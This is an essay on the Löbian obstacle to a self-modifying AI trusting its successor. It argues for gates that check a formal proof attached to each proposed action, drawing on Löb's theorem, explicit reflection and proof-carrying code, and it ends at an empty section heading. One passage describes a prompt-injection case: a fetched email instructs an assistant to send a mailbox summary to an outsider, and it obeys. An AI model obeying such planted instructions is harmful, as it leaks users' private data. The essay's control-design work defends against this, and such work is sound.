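# Checking each proof of a successor AI's actions instead of trusting its reasoning as a whole

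## Why a reasoner cannot vouch for its successor's proofs in general

An AI system that can rewrite its own code, or build a second system to carry on its work, has to judge beforehand whether the result will behave well. Researchers who study self-improving agents call the resulting agent or program a successor. The strictest standard for approving a successor requires the original system, or parent, to prove mathematically that the successor's actions will serve the parent's goal before creating it.

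This standard conflicts with a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If the successor also decides by proof, and its logic is as strong as the parent's, the parent cannot in general prove that the successor's conclusions are true. One way around the problem is not to trust the successor's reasoning, but to require a written proof with each action it proposes and have a simple program check that proof before the action is taken.

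### Proofs that a program can check

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms together with rules of inference, which produce new statements from old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that there must be a mechanical procedure for deciding whether a statement is an axiom, and another for deciding whether a step applies a rule correctly. A program can therefore decide whether any finite list of formulas is a proof by testing whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Finding proofs is much harder. For a consistent system with even a modest amount of arithmetic, no program can decide for every sentence whether a proof of it exists.

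The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms fix how adding one, addition and multiplication behave. They also include induction, which says that if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number. Induction is infinitely many axioms, one for each formula that could express a property, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is much stronger and is more than enough for ordinary mathematics.

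Formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, so a fixed code can assign a number to each. "The number x codes a proof of the formula with code y" is then a relation between numbers, and Peano arithmetic can express it. Adding "there is an x such that" in front gives an arithmetical sentence about φ, the provability statement □φ, which means that some proof of φ exists in the system but does not provide that proof.

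A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Equivalently, it does not prove an absurdity such as 0 = 1, which logicians write ⊥, so ¬□⊥ expresses consistency inside arithmetic. Soundness asks for more: everything that the system proves must be true. No single sentence of the system's own language can express this, because (by a theorem of Alfred Tarski) no formula of that language can define truth for the language. Logicians use a list of sentences instead, one for every φ:

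□φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ").

This list is the soundness schema. Anyone who believes that Peano arithmetic proves only truths will accept every item on it.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system T containing elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, written ¬□⊥. This result, his second incompleteness theorem, does not rule out a proof of T's consistency in another system. For example, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic in 1936, using a form of induction that Peano arithmetic itself cannot justify.

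Consistency is not enough for an agent. Suppose that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and add to it the false axiom "Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction". The enlarged system is still consistent. Otherwise Peano arithmetic would refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An agent that reasoned in this system would never contradict itself but would still believe falsehoods. To act on a proof, an agent needs to get from "this is provable" to "this is true", and Löb's theorem is about that step.

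By Löb's theorem, a system T at least as strong as Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ if and only if it proves φ, where φ is any sentence and □φ means that φ is provable in T.

Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ" exactly when it proves φ. One direction is trivial, since a system that proves φ also proves every conditional that ends in φ. The other direction is Löb's theorem. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If Peano arithmetic has no proof of the conjecture, it also has no proof of the conditional "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that what Peano arithmetic proves is true of the numbers, yet Peano arithmetic can prove the formal version of this only for sentences it already proves. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem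 is a special case. The sentence ¬□⊥, which says that no contradiction is provable, is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so a system that proved it would, by Löb's theorem, prove the contradiction ⊥.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence. *Löb's Theorem*, a 2016 paper on self-referential programs, introduces the idea with the example "if this sentence is provable, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that whatever is provable is true. Now suppose the sentence is provable. Then it is true and its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if the sentence is provable, then Santa Claus exists, which is the sentence itself. The sentence is therefore provable, and Santa Claus exists. This absurd conclusion comes from the assumption that whatever is provable is true.

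The formal version, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives it, uses three facts about provability in T:

- P1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- P2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- P3: T proves □A → □□A.

It also uses the diagonal lemma, a standard result that gives a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ (□S → φ). Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. T proves S → (□S → φ), which is half of the equivalence. P1 and P2 turn this into □S → (□□S → □φ).
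2. P3 gives □S → □□S, so T proves □S → □φ.
3. By assumption T proves □φ → φ. Chaining the two, T proves □S → φ.
4. But □S → φ is equivalent to S. So T proves S, and by P1 it proves □S.
5. From □S and □S → φ, T proves φ.

The argument does not depend on what φ is about, so φ could be a claim about what happens when a robot moves its arm.

### The parent, the successor and the missing step

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They call an agent "tiling" if it builds a slightly better version of itself, which builds a better version in turn, and so on. The entry *Tiling Agents* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, describes trust in this setting as a formal proof that the later agents' conclusions will be true.

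Their model has two agents. The parent, A1, reasons in a formal system T and has a goal G, which is a statement about the world that it wants to make true. One of the things A1 can do is build a successor, A0, which also reasons in T. A0 follows a single rule: it takes an action b only after it has proved, in T, that if it takes b then G comes about. (The full model also allows A0 to do nothing, and asks A1 to establish that inaction is harmless.)

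Yudkowsky and Herreshoff add a restriction on what A1 may know. It should not have to work out which actions A0 will choose, because a successor whose every choice the parent can predict is hardly smarter than the parent. A1 can read A0's code, confirm that the motors respond only to a valid proof, and reason about A0's actions in general. Writing b for "A0 takes action b", what it learns from the code is this:

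for every action b, b → □(b → G).

In words, A0 acts only where a proof exists that the action achieves the goal. What A1 needs before it can approve A0 is the same line without the box:

for every action b, b → G.

A1 has to infer b → G from □(b → G), that is, conclude that the statement is true because A0 proved it. This inference is an instance of the soundness schema for T, A1's own system, and by Löb's theorem T proves that instance only if it already proves b → G. So A1 can rely on A0's proof about an action only if A1 could have proved the same thing without relying on A0. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, is worse for all actions at once, because A1 would have to prove that every action open to A0 achieves G, including the foolish ones. If A1 could prove that, A0's care in choosing would make no difference.

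The obstacle arises even when A0 is an exact copy of A1. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, treat an agent's decision to leave its own code alone as a choice of successor, and the obstacle applies there too. They also point out an asymmetry between the agent and its designers. The designers argue that A1 acts only on what T proves, and that what T proves is true, so A1's actions are good. This argument works if T is sound. A1 cannot justify A0 in the same way, because the premise that what T proves is true is not available to it inside T.

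Giving A1 the premise as an extra axiom does not help. One can construct a system that contains the soundness schema for itself, but such a system proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. It therefore proves both that every action achieves G and that no action does.

Fallenstein and Soares use what they call the procrastination paradox to show, without formal logic, how full trust in a later self can go wrong. An agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. At each moment it can press the button, or it can leave itself unchanged and face the same choice a moment later. If it fully trusts its later self, it may reason that at the next moment it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. The same argument applies at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button.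 An agent that reasons in plain ZFC cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button. On Fallenstein and Soares's reading, the Löbian obstacle prevents it from procrastinating. A good solution therefore has to let the parent trust its successor more than ZFC allows, but not so much that it can put things off forever.

### A chain of weaker successors

The simplest repair is to have each agent reason in a stronger system than its successor does. A system cannot prove the soundness schema for itself, but it can contain the schema for a weaker system. Start with T₀ = ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus the schema for T₁, and so on. A parent that reasons in T₇ can now take the missing step for a successor that reasons in T₆, because the axioms of T₇ include the soundness schema for T₆. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₅. After seven rewrites,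 the agent reasons in T₀ and cannot approve any successor by this argument.

Starting at a higher stage only postpones the end. Logicians can continue the sequence past all the finite stages by labeling further stages with infinite ordinals, but any strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite. An agent at the first infinite stage has to choose some finite stage for its successor, and each later successor has to be at a lower stage than the one before it.

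Each step down also weakens the successor mathematically. According to Goodstein's theorem, every member of a certain family of number sequences eventually reaches 0. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular starting number, but it cannot prove the general statement. Adding the soundness schema for Peano arithmetic, in the version that covers statements about an arbitrary number n, makes the general statement provable. The larger system proves that Peano arithmetic proves every case, and the schema lets it conclude that every case is true. A successor one level down loses theorems like this, even though the agent is rewriting itself in order to improve.

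Fallenstein and Soares call this repair unsatisfactory and report more promising results for restricted classes of statements. They concede that no real agent will deal with the physical world by formal proof alone, but they defend the model by arguing that formal logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that a self-improving system would probably use it wherever it needed very high confidence in some property of its next version. That seems reasonable for such properties, but it leaves open how much of the obstacle remains in other cases. As Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note in *Understanding Trust* (2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason in probabilities, though he did not show that such agents can approve their successors. Fallenstein and Soares are more cautious, because a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano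 and colleagues designed to get around Löb's theorem suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

Agents that act on proofs can address this problem without a weaker successor or a new theory of trust. In the 2013 model, A1 must give its approval before it sees any of A0's proofs, so it knows only that a proof will exist. Instead, A0 could attach a full written proof to each action it proposes, and the action would go ahead only if a checking program accepted every line. A1 can follow a valid proof of b → G in T to conclude b → G, but it cannot in general draw that conclusion from the statement □(b → G) alone.

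Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent in which a clever but not fully trusted component suggests an action, together with a formal proof in a theory T that the action is at least as good as a default, such as doing nothing. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default. Anyone who believes that the theorems of T are true can conclude that the agent does at least as well as the default, however the component came up with its suggestions.

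## Why checking one given proof avoids the problem

An agent that checks the proof attached to each suggestion doesn't have to assume that everything T proves is true. It relies on much weaker statements, each about a single text, and T can prove each one.

### One text at a time

Write p:φ for "the text p is a proof of φ in T". The provability statement □φ then says that there is some p with p:φ. Now take any particular text p and any sentence φ. T proves

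p:φ → φ ("if p is a proof of φ, then φ").

There are two cases.

1. The text p is a proof of φ. Then T proves φ, and therefore the conditional as well.
2. The text p is not a proof of φ. A program can establish this by going through p line by line, and T can reproduce any such finite computation. So T proves that p is not a proof of φ, and a conditional whose condition is false holds whatever comes after it.

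Nogina (2014) gives this argument for Peano arithmetic in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*. The principle is called explicit reflection, and Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, traces it to a suggestion Gödel made in 1938.

Peano arithmetic proves "if the text '0 = 0' is a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", because the text is clearly not such a proof. It proves the corresponding conditional for every other text that anyone could write down, whether or not the conjecture is true. But by Löb's theorem, it proves "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it proves the conjecture.

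The difference lies in a quantifier. Suppose T could prove all the conditionals for φ in a single statement:

for every p, p:φ → φ.

Since p does not occur in φ, the statement is equivalent to "if there is any p with p:φ, then φ", which is □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it already proves φ.

The two-case argument does not extend to the single statement, because we drew the distinction between the cases from outside T. For a given text, T needs only the proof that fits that text, and the two kinds of proof are quite different, since one contains a proof of φ and the other contains a computation. We can even carry out the argument inside T. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) notes, following Solomon Feferman, that T proves that for every p, T can prove p:φ → φ. But T still cannot prove that for every p, p:φ → φ.

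Artemov explains the gap by looking at the structures that satisfy the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Some contain infinitely large elements in addition to the ordinary numbers, and no formula of arithmetic can separate the ordinary numbers from the infinitely large ones. In some of these structures, an infinitely large element satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". A statement about every x has to cover that element, even though it doesn't correspond to any text that someone could write. A checker avoids this problem because it receives only actual texts.

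### A machine and its assistant

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) adapts an example from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. A machine M reasons in T and may perform an action α once it has established a sentence A. To save work, M builds an assistant, M′, which also reasons in T and sends M a message when it has proved A. Suppose the message arrives.

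M knows how M′ works, so it can conclude that A is provable in T (□A). But its permission to do α depends on A itself. To infer A from □A, M needs an instance of the soundness schema, which it can prove only if it can prove A on its own. Weaver concludes that M′ could convince M only by giving a line-by-line account of the proof.

Suppose M′ sends the proof p. M checks it and finds that it accepts every axiom and is entitled to make every inference itself. M has then proved A, and it may do α. M never uses the fact that M′ reasons in T, so the check would be just as valid if M′ had a bug, guessed p, or found it by reasoning that M would reject. If M′ sent only the bare message, M would have to rely on M′ working as designed and on T being right about A.

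Weaver presents this as a paradox, since M knows beforehand how the check will come out but still has to run it. Explicit reflection doesn't offer a shortcut. M could compute that p:A holds and use the conditional p:A → A to conclude A, but when p is a genuine proof, the two-case argument builds the proof of that conditional out of p. If the proof is too long to write out, M can't reach A this way.

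Before moving on to a more elaborate repair, Weaver considers a simple one, which is to reprogram M so that □A licenses any action that A licenses. M would then follow the rule that once it has proved □φ, it can infer φ.

### Four ways of getting from a proof to its conclusion

The rule lies between checking a proof and adopting the soundness schema. The schema has a weaker version for single sentences and a stronger one for statements about an arbitrary number n. The table compares these four options for a T that contains Peano arithmetic and proves only truths.

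| | What it permits | What T can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Checked proof | From a particular text p that passes the check, conclude φ | p:φ → φ, for every particular p and every φ |
| Rule | After proving □φ outright, conclude φ | Not that the rule is safe, although following it yields no new theorems |
| Schema for single sentences | Use □φ → φ anywhere in an argument, even under a supposition | □φ → φ only where T proves φ |
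| Quantified schema | For all n at once, pass from "φ(n) is provable" to φ(n) | Only the instances where T proves "for every n, φ(n)" |

The last entry also follows from Löb's theorem. T can verify that if it proves "for every n, φ(n)", then it proves each φ(n). So an instance of the quantified schema implies the ordinary instance for the sentence "for every n, φ(n)", and T proves that ordinary instance only if it proves the sentence.

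The rule applies only when T has proved □φ unconditionally. The parent A1 in the 2013 model has only a conditional result. From its successor's code, A1 learns b → □(b → G), meaning that if the successor takes action b, there is a proof that b achieves the goal G. The schema would let A1 reason under the assumption that the successor takes b, but the rule does not, so the Löbian obstacle remains.

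Weaver gives a related example. Suppose M proves "A or □A". Then α ought to be permissible either way, since A permits it directly and □A permits it by the rule. But M has proved neither A nor □A, so the rule doesn't apply. Letting M ignore the word "provable" altogether would be worse. Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Removing "it proves" in both places gives "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

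Consistency of T is also not enough to make the rule safe. Recall the consistent system that adds to Peano arithmetic the false axiom "Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction". This system proves □⊥ about itself, because it proves everything that Peano arithmetic proves. An agent that reasoned in this system and followed the rule would infer ⊥. The rule is safe if every provability statement that T proves is true. In that case the rule adds no theorems, since a true □φ means that a proof of φ exists, but it saves the agent the work of finding or reading that proof.

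To prove in T that the rule is safe, M would have to prove the case φ = ⊥, which is □□⊥ → □⊥. This means that if T proves its own inconsistency, then T is inconsistent. It is the instance of the soundness schema for the sentence □⊥, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. A machine that follows the rule therefore relies on a fact about T that it cannot prove in T. Checking a given proof avoids this because it relies on the axioms and inference rules the machine already uses.

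### When every instance is provable

Sometimes the sentence that licenses an action is general, such as "for every n, A(n)". M might prove that each instance is provable, "for every n, □A(n)", and then try to conclude that A(n) holds for every n. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether one could design a formal system that always allows this step. Weaver answers that no consistent system containing Peano arithmetic can do this, and takes the reason from a 1962 paper by Feferman.

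Let A(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". Reasoning inside T, take any n.

- If n does not code such a proof, a finite computation confirms it, so T proves A(n).
- If n does code such a proof, T is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so T proves A(n) in this case too.

So T proves "for every n, □A(n)". But "for every n, A(n)" is the statement that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T does not prove that.

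The second case shows how weak the conclusion is. T has proved that a proof of each instance exists, but it has not ruled out that some of those proofs come from a contradiction. More generally, Gadsby states that for any property F that a computation can decide, T proves "for every n, □F(n)" exactly when it proves "if T is consistent, then F(n) for every n".

This may not matter much for an agent that acts one step at a time. If its next action depends on A(n) for one particular n, it can check a proof of that instance. It needs the general statement only to settle all the cases together, before it knows which will come up.

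### A logic with the proofs written in

Logicians usually study □ with a system called GL, whose characteristic axiom is Löb's theorem in symbols: □(□φ → φ) → □φ. The box hides the proof, so GL cannot distinguish a proof in hand from one that merely exists. Artemov's logic of proofs replaces the box with terms that stand for particular proofs. A formula t:F says that t is a proof of F, and there are three operations for building new proofs from old ones:

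- *Application.* If s proves F → G and t proves F, then s·t proves G.
- *Sum.* If either s or t proves F, then s+t proves F.
- *Proof checking.* If t proves F, then !t proves that t proves F.

The remaining axiom is explicit reflection, t:F → F, for every term t and formula F. Aguilera and Fernández-Duque report in *Verification Logic* that Artemov proved the logic sound and complete when its terms are read as derivations in Peano arithmetic. So this logic can include reflection as an axiom without inconsistency, whereas GL cannot include the corresponding principle, □F → F.

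Nogina studied formulas that mix the two notations, where the order matters. A companion paper, *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* (2014), shows that Peano arithmetic cannot in general prove □(p:φ) → φ, "if T proves that p is a proof of φ, then φ". When φ is ⊥, this formula amounts to the statement that T is consistent. T can refute p:⊥ for any actual text p, so a T-proof of p:⊥ would make T inconsistent. Even for a fixed text p, therefore, T can derive φ from "p passes the check" but cannot in general derive it from "T proves that p passes the check".

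The reverse order is p:□φ → φ, "if p is a proof that φ is provable, then φ". Peano arithmetic proves this for each particular p, by a version of the two-case argument. If p is a proof of □φ, then □φ is true, since Peano arithmetic proves only truths. So a proof of φ exists, and Peano arithmetic proves φ and therefore the conditional. This does not let M accept a checked proof of □A in place of a checked proof of A, because the argument relies on the soundness of Peano arithmetic from outside and gives M no proof of A to read. Peano arithmetic also cannot verify that the argument always works. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2024) shows that Peano arithmetic can prove "p is not a proof of □⊥" for each particular p, but does not prove that it can do so for every p. For explicit reflection, it does prove the corresponding general fact. A checker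 that accepted proofs of □φ as if they were proofs of φ would be following the rule, with the additional trust that the rule requires.

### Can a system prove its consistency case by case?

Artemov uses explicit proofs to argue for a much bolder conclusion, that Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency if one states consistency the way he believes David Hilbert meant it. Consistency is then an infinite series of statements: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. A proof of a series has two parts. The first is a selector, a computable function s that produces a proof s(n) of the nth statement. The second is an ordinary finite proof, in Peano arithmetic, that s succeeds for every n.

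His selector works on one derivation D at a time.

1. It computes an upper bound on the logical complexity of the formulas in D.
2. It writes down a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity. Peano arithmetic can define truth for each such level, although by Tarski's theorem it cannot define truth for all its formulas together.
3. It proves that the axioms in D are true in this sense, that the inference rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true.
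4. It concludes that D does not end in 0 = 1.

Peano arithmetic can verify that these steps succeed for every D. Artemov says that Gödel's theorem instead rules out a single definition of truth that works for all derivations. In his 2026 survey, he also says that the result removes a perceived logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves.

Other logicians accept the mathematics but dispute how it is described. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, part of a 2019 mailing-list exchange, the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck considered the property that Feferman's argument establishes, that T proves each statement in the series. Heck observed that a weak fragment of Peano arithmetic proves that even Peano arithmetic with 0 = 1 added as an axiom has this property. That system is plainly inconsistent, so the property is not worth much as a notion of consistency. Artemov replied that this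 was a misunderstanding, because he had discussed that notion only to reject it. Heck answered that Artemov's proof was simply an informal proof of the same thing.

Artemov acknowledges the problem. He describes a selector that checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 and, if it does, derives the desired statement from the contradiction. This selector meets the formal definition, and Peano arithmetic verifies it, but Artemov refuses to call it a proof of consistency. He accepts his own selector because it formalizes a meaningful mathematical argument. He points out that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also depends on an informal judgment about which formula expresses consistency. This is a fair reply to another logician, but it is less useful to someone building a checker, because the checker can apply only the formal definition.

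Gadsby takes no side in the dispute, but one result in that paper seems to me the most telling. T has a selector proof of the consistency of a system W exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent", which it does trivially when W = T.

The outcome of this dispute changes little for the parent and its successor. Selector proofs add no theorems to Peano arithmetic, so □φ → φ remains unprovable wherever it was unprovable before. Getting from "s(n) is a proof of F(n), for every n" to "F(n), for every n" would require the quantified schema. If one knows only that each F(n) is provable, one must trust T's provability statements to be sure that the proofs exist. With a selector, one can instead run it on n and check whether the output is a proof of F(n).

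### A proof in the checker's own system

So far we have assumed that M and M′ work in the same system. M′ might instead reason in a stronger system U and send M a proof of A in U. M can check this proof just as easily, because checking is a computation and T can reproduce computations about U as well as about itself. But M then establishes only that U proves A.

The two-case argument fails in its first case. If p is a proof of φ in U, then U proves φ, but this doesn't show that T does. T can verify by computation that p is such a proof, so if T also proved "if p is a proof of φ in U, then φ", it would prove φ. T therefore proves this conditional only when it proves φ.

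A one-line proof shows this. Let T be Peano arithmetic and let U be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent". In U, that axiom alone is a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent. M can easily confirm that the line is an axiom of U, but it still cannot conclude in T that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This axiom is true, but if U instead had the false axiom "Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction", an equally short and valid proof would have a false conclusion, and checking it more carefully would not help.

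Case-by-case reassurance about U is not available either. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed independently in 2019 that Peano arithmetic has no selector proof that Peano arithmetic plus its own consistency statement is consistent. Artemov's method therefore does not extend to the system that M′ uses in the example.

To act on proofs in U, M would have to add the missing axioms of U to its own system, or assume that U is right about A. If U is weaker, so that T proves all its axioms, M can replace each axiom with its proof in T and get a proof that it accepts. M′ may search in U, or by methods that belong to no formal system, as long as the proof it sends is in T. If T is Peano arithmetic, M′ can't send such a proof of the general form of Goodstein's theorem, even if it reasons in a system strong enough to prove the theorem.

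## How a proof-checking gate handles an action, a program or a self-modification

A checker only decides whether a text is a valid proof of a given sentence. The gate supplies that sentence, connects it to the proposed action, and holds the action back until the check is finished. It treats the successor as an untrusted proposer of actions and proofs, and ignores how the successor came up with them.

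### One proposal from start to finish

The procedure has four steps.

1. The proposer submits an action a and a text p.
2. The gate combines a with the specification, which states formally what every action must achieve or preserve. The result is a sentence φ about this particular action.
3. The checker tests whether p is a valid proof in T that ends in φ.
4. If p passes, the gate carries out a. If not, it applies the fallback, such as doing nothing.

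The proposer can usually try again after a refusal. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI systems to write proofs about software in this way. It won't matter if they produce nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and make them retry.

In a small example from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, the goal is for a pair of registers (storage cells in a processor) to hold two numbers with sum 8 and product 12. Let both registers start at 0, and let an action write one number into each.

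Suppose the proposer submits (2, 6). The gate substitutes these numbers into the specification and gets the sentence "2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12". The axioms of Peano arithmetic give 2 + 0 = 2, and a proof can count up from there to 2 + 6 = 8. A similar calculation gives the product. The checker accepts the proof, and the gate writes 2 and 6 into the registers.

If the proposer submits (3, 5), the sentence becomes "3 + 5 = 8 and 3 × 5 = 12". The sum is right, but the product is 15. Peano arithmetic refutes the sentence, so if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no proof of the sentence exists, and the gate will reject any text the proposer attaches. The registers stay at 0, which doesn't achieve the goal either, since 0 + 0 is not 8.

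The gate must write φ itself, because a proof is useful only if its last line is about the action that the gate is about to take. If the proposer could choose the sentence, it could submit the action (3, 5) with a valid proof that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, or send a proof of 0 = 0 with every action. The checker would accept both proofs, because each proves the sentence that came with it. The same failure could happen by accident if a bug made the proposer mix up two proposals.

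For the same reason, the gate must carry out the same copy of the action that it used to derive φ. If the proposer changed (2, 6) to (3, 5) after the check, the proof would no longer apply.

### How single checks can cover a whole run

Actions that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Suppose a successor is allowed to spend 100 in total and proposes payments of 40, 35 and 30. If the specification only limits each payment to 100, the gate passes all three and the successor spends 105. All three proofs are valid and their conclusions are true, but each conclusion covers one payment without counting the others.

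The specification should instead describe how a payment changes the running total. Let s be the amount spent so far. For a proposed payment x, the gate now derives the sentence s + x ≤ 100.

| Proposed payment | Spent before | Sentence to prove | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 + 40 ≤ 100 | Paid, total 40 |
| 35 | 40 | 40 + 35 ≤ 100 | Paid, total 75 |
| 30 | 75 | 75 + 30 ≤ 100 | Refused, total stays 75 |

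The third payment fails because only 25 remain. The gate would still pass a later payment of 25 or less.

The condition s ≤ 100 is an invariant, which means that it holds at the start and every permitted step preserves it. The total s starts at 0, an accepted payment keeps it at or below 100, and a refused payment doesn't change it. By induction, the total never exceeds 100, however many payments are requested.

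This argument needs every accepted sentence to be true, which the parent learns from each proof as it arrives, not beforehand.

Designers can easily choose the wrong invariant. Suppose the bank makes each payment a week after approval, and the gate counts only money that has left the account. Two invoices for 60 can then pass on the same day, since 0 + 60 ≤ 100 both times, and a week later the successor has spent 120. The total has to include approved payments that the bank has not yet made. Two gates that share one budget can fail in a similar way if both read that 25 remain and each approves a payment of 20.

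Some invariants restrict where data can go rather than limiting a quantity. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* describes an email assistant with one tool for fetching mail and another for sending it. A fetched message contains an instruction to send a summary of the mailbox to an outside address, and the assistant obeys. Fetching mail and writing to outsiders are both acceptable, but sending outsiders what was in the mailbox is harmful. Meijer's policy therefore forbids any flow of data from fetched mail into the body of a message to an address outside the company.

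### Proof-carrying code

Engineers built gates of this kind for programs long before anyone proposed them for AI successors. An operating system's kernel is its core and has access to the whole machine. Applications can run faster if the kernel lets them install their own small programs inside it, but a faulty program there can damage everything else. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had the kernel accept machine code from an untrusted source if it came with a formal proof that it obeyed a safety policy published by the kernel's designers. They called this proof-carrying code.

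One way to define safety is to imagine a processor that tests every memory access and halts if the policy forbids it. A program is safe if it never causes such a halt. The real processor doesn't make these tests, but if a proof shows that the program would pass them all, the program behaves the same way on both processors.

The kernel turns code into a logical sentence by working backward from the last instruction. An instruction that reads memory adds the requirement "this address is readable", and one that writes adds "this address is writable". A conditional jump splits the requirements into two cases. The finished sentence is the claim that all the requirements hold whenever the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, which describes what the kernel guarantees about each call.

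One of their examples is a program of seven instructions that works on a table entry inside the kernel. The entry has a tag at address a and a data word at a + 8. The precondition says that the program may read both, and may write the data word if the tag is not 0. The program adds 1 to the data word when the tag permits it. Necula and Lee deliberately made the code roundabout, so that it finds the tag by subtracting 8 from the address of the data word. For every address a and every memory state that satisfy the precondition, the proof has to establish the following:

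- a + 8 is readable.
- a + 8 − 8 is readable.
- If the tag at a + 8 − 8 is not 0, then a + 8 is writable.

The precondition implies all of this once the proof shows that a + 8 − 8 = a. On a 64-bit processor, where addition wraps around, this holds only if a fits in a register, which the precondition requires. Checking the whole proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

The kernel computes the sentence to be proved from the code it has received, so tampering gains an attacker very little. If someone changes the code, the sentence will probably change too, and the old proof will no longer fit. If someone changes the proof, the check will fail unless the new proof is also valid and proves the right sentence. If someone changes both and the check still succeeds, the new program also obeys the policy. Necula and Lee point out that a digital signature is weaker evidence, because it shows only where the code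 came from, and the signer may have signed an unsafe program.

Necula and Lee's main experiment used packet filters, small programs that look at each packet arriving from a network and decide whether an application should receive it. Under the policy, a filter could read only the packet and a small scratch area, and could write only to the scratch area. It could jump only forward, so it was certain to finish, and it had to leave certain registers alone. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and tested them on a DEC Alpha workstation with a 175 MHz processor.

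| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check proof (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The checker was about five pages of C. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the proving program ran without help, thousands of times longer than checking one took.

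Necula and Lee compared their proof-carrying filters with three other ways of keeping foreign code safe, using 200,000 packets recorded on a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. The standard method, the BSD Packet Filter, interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs, and was about ten times slower. *Proof-Carrying Code*, a follow-up paper by Necula, reports that filters written in the safe part of the language Modula-3 took about twice as long as the proof-carrying ones. The proof-carrying filters were about 25 percent faster than filters that used software fault isolation, in which a tool inserts checks into the machine code before it runs.

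The comparison with software fault isolation shows most clearly what the proofs saved. Necula and Lee inserted the checks into the same hand-written filters, so the checks account for most of the difference. The larger gaps also reflect the overhead of interpretation, or a compiler's inability to match hand-tuned code. For example, there was no way to tell the Modula-3 compiler that every packet is at least 64 bytes long, which would have let it drop some checks.

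The time saved on each packet eventually makes up for the time spent checking the proof. For the TCP filter, this took 1,200 packets when compared with the BSD Packet Filter, 10,500 with Modula-3 and 28,000 with software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets is less than half a minute of traffic.

The policy covers memory and termination but not which packets a filter should accept, so a filter that rejected every packet would pass the check. In the register example, however, the specification was the goal itself, so any accepted action also achieved it.

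Loops need an invariant for much the same reason as the budget did. Without one, the kernel can't work backward through instructions that may repeat any number of times, so the code has to come with a condition that holds each time the program reaches the top of the loop. Necula gives the example of a routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The invariant is that one register holds a well-formed list and another holds an integer. The proof must show that this is true when the loop begins, that each pass keeps it true, and that the result is an integer when the list runs out.

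The producer of the code may supply the loop invariant, but not the sentence to prove. The gate writes that sentence and includes in it the invariant and the requirements that the invariant holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves it. If the invariant is false or useless, the producer can't prove the sentence.

In a separate test, Necula and Lee certified a 39-instruction routine that uses a loop to compute a checksum for packet headers. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's own C version. The file with the proof was 1,610 bytes, and the check took 3.6 milliseconds. They had to write the loop invariant by hand, which they considered the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically for general assembly-language programs.

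### One proof for an action, or one for a program

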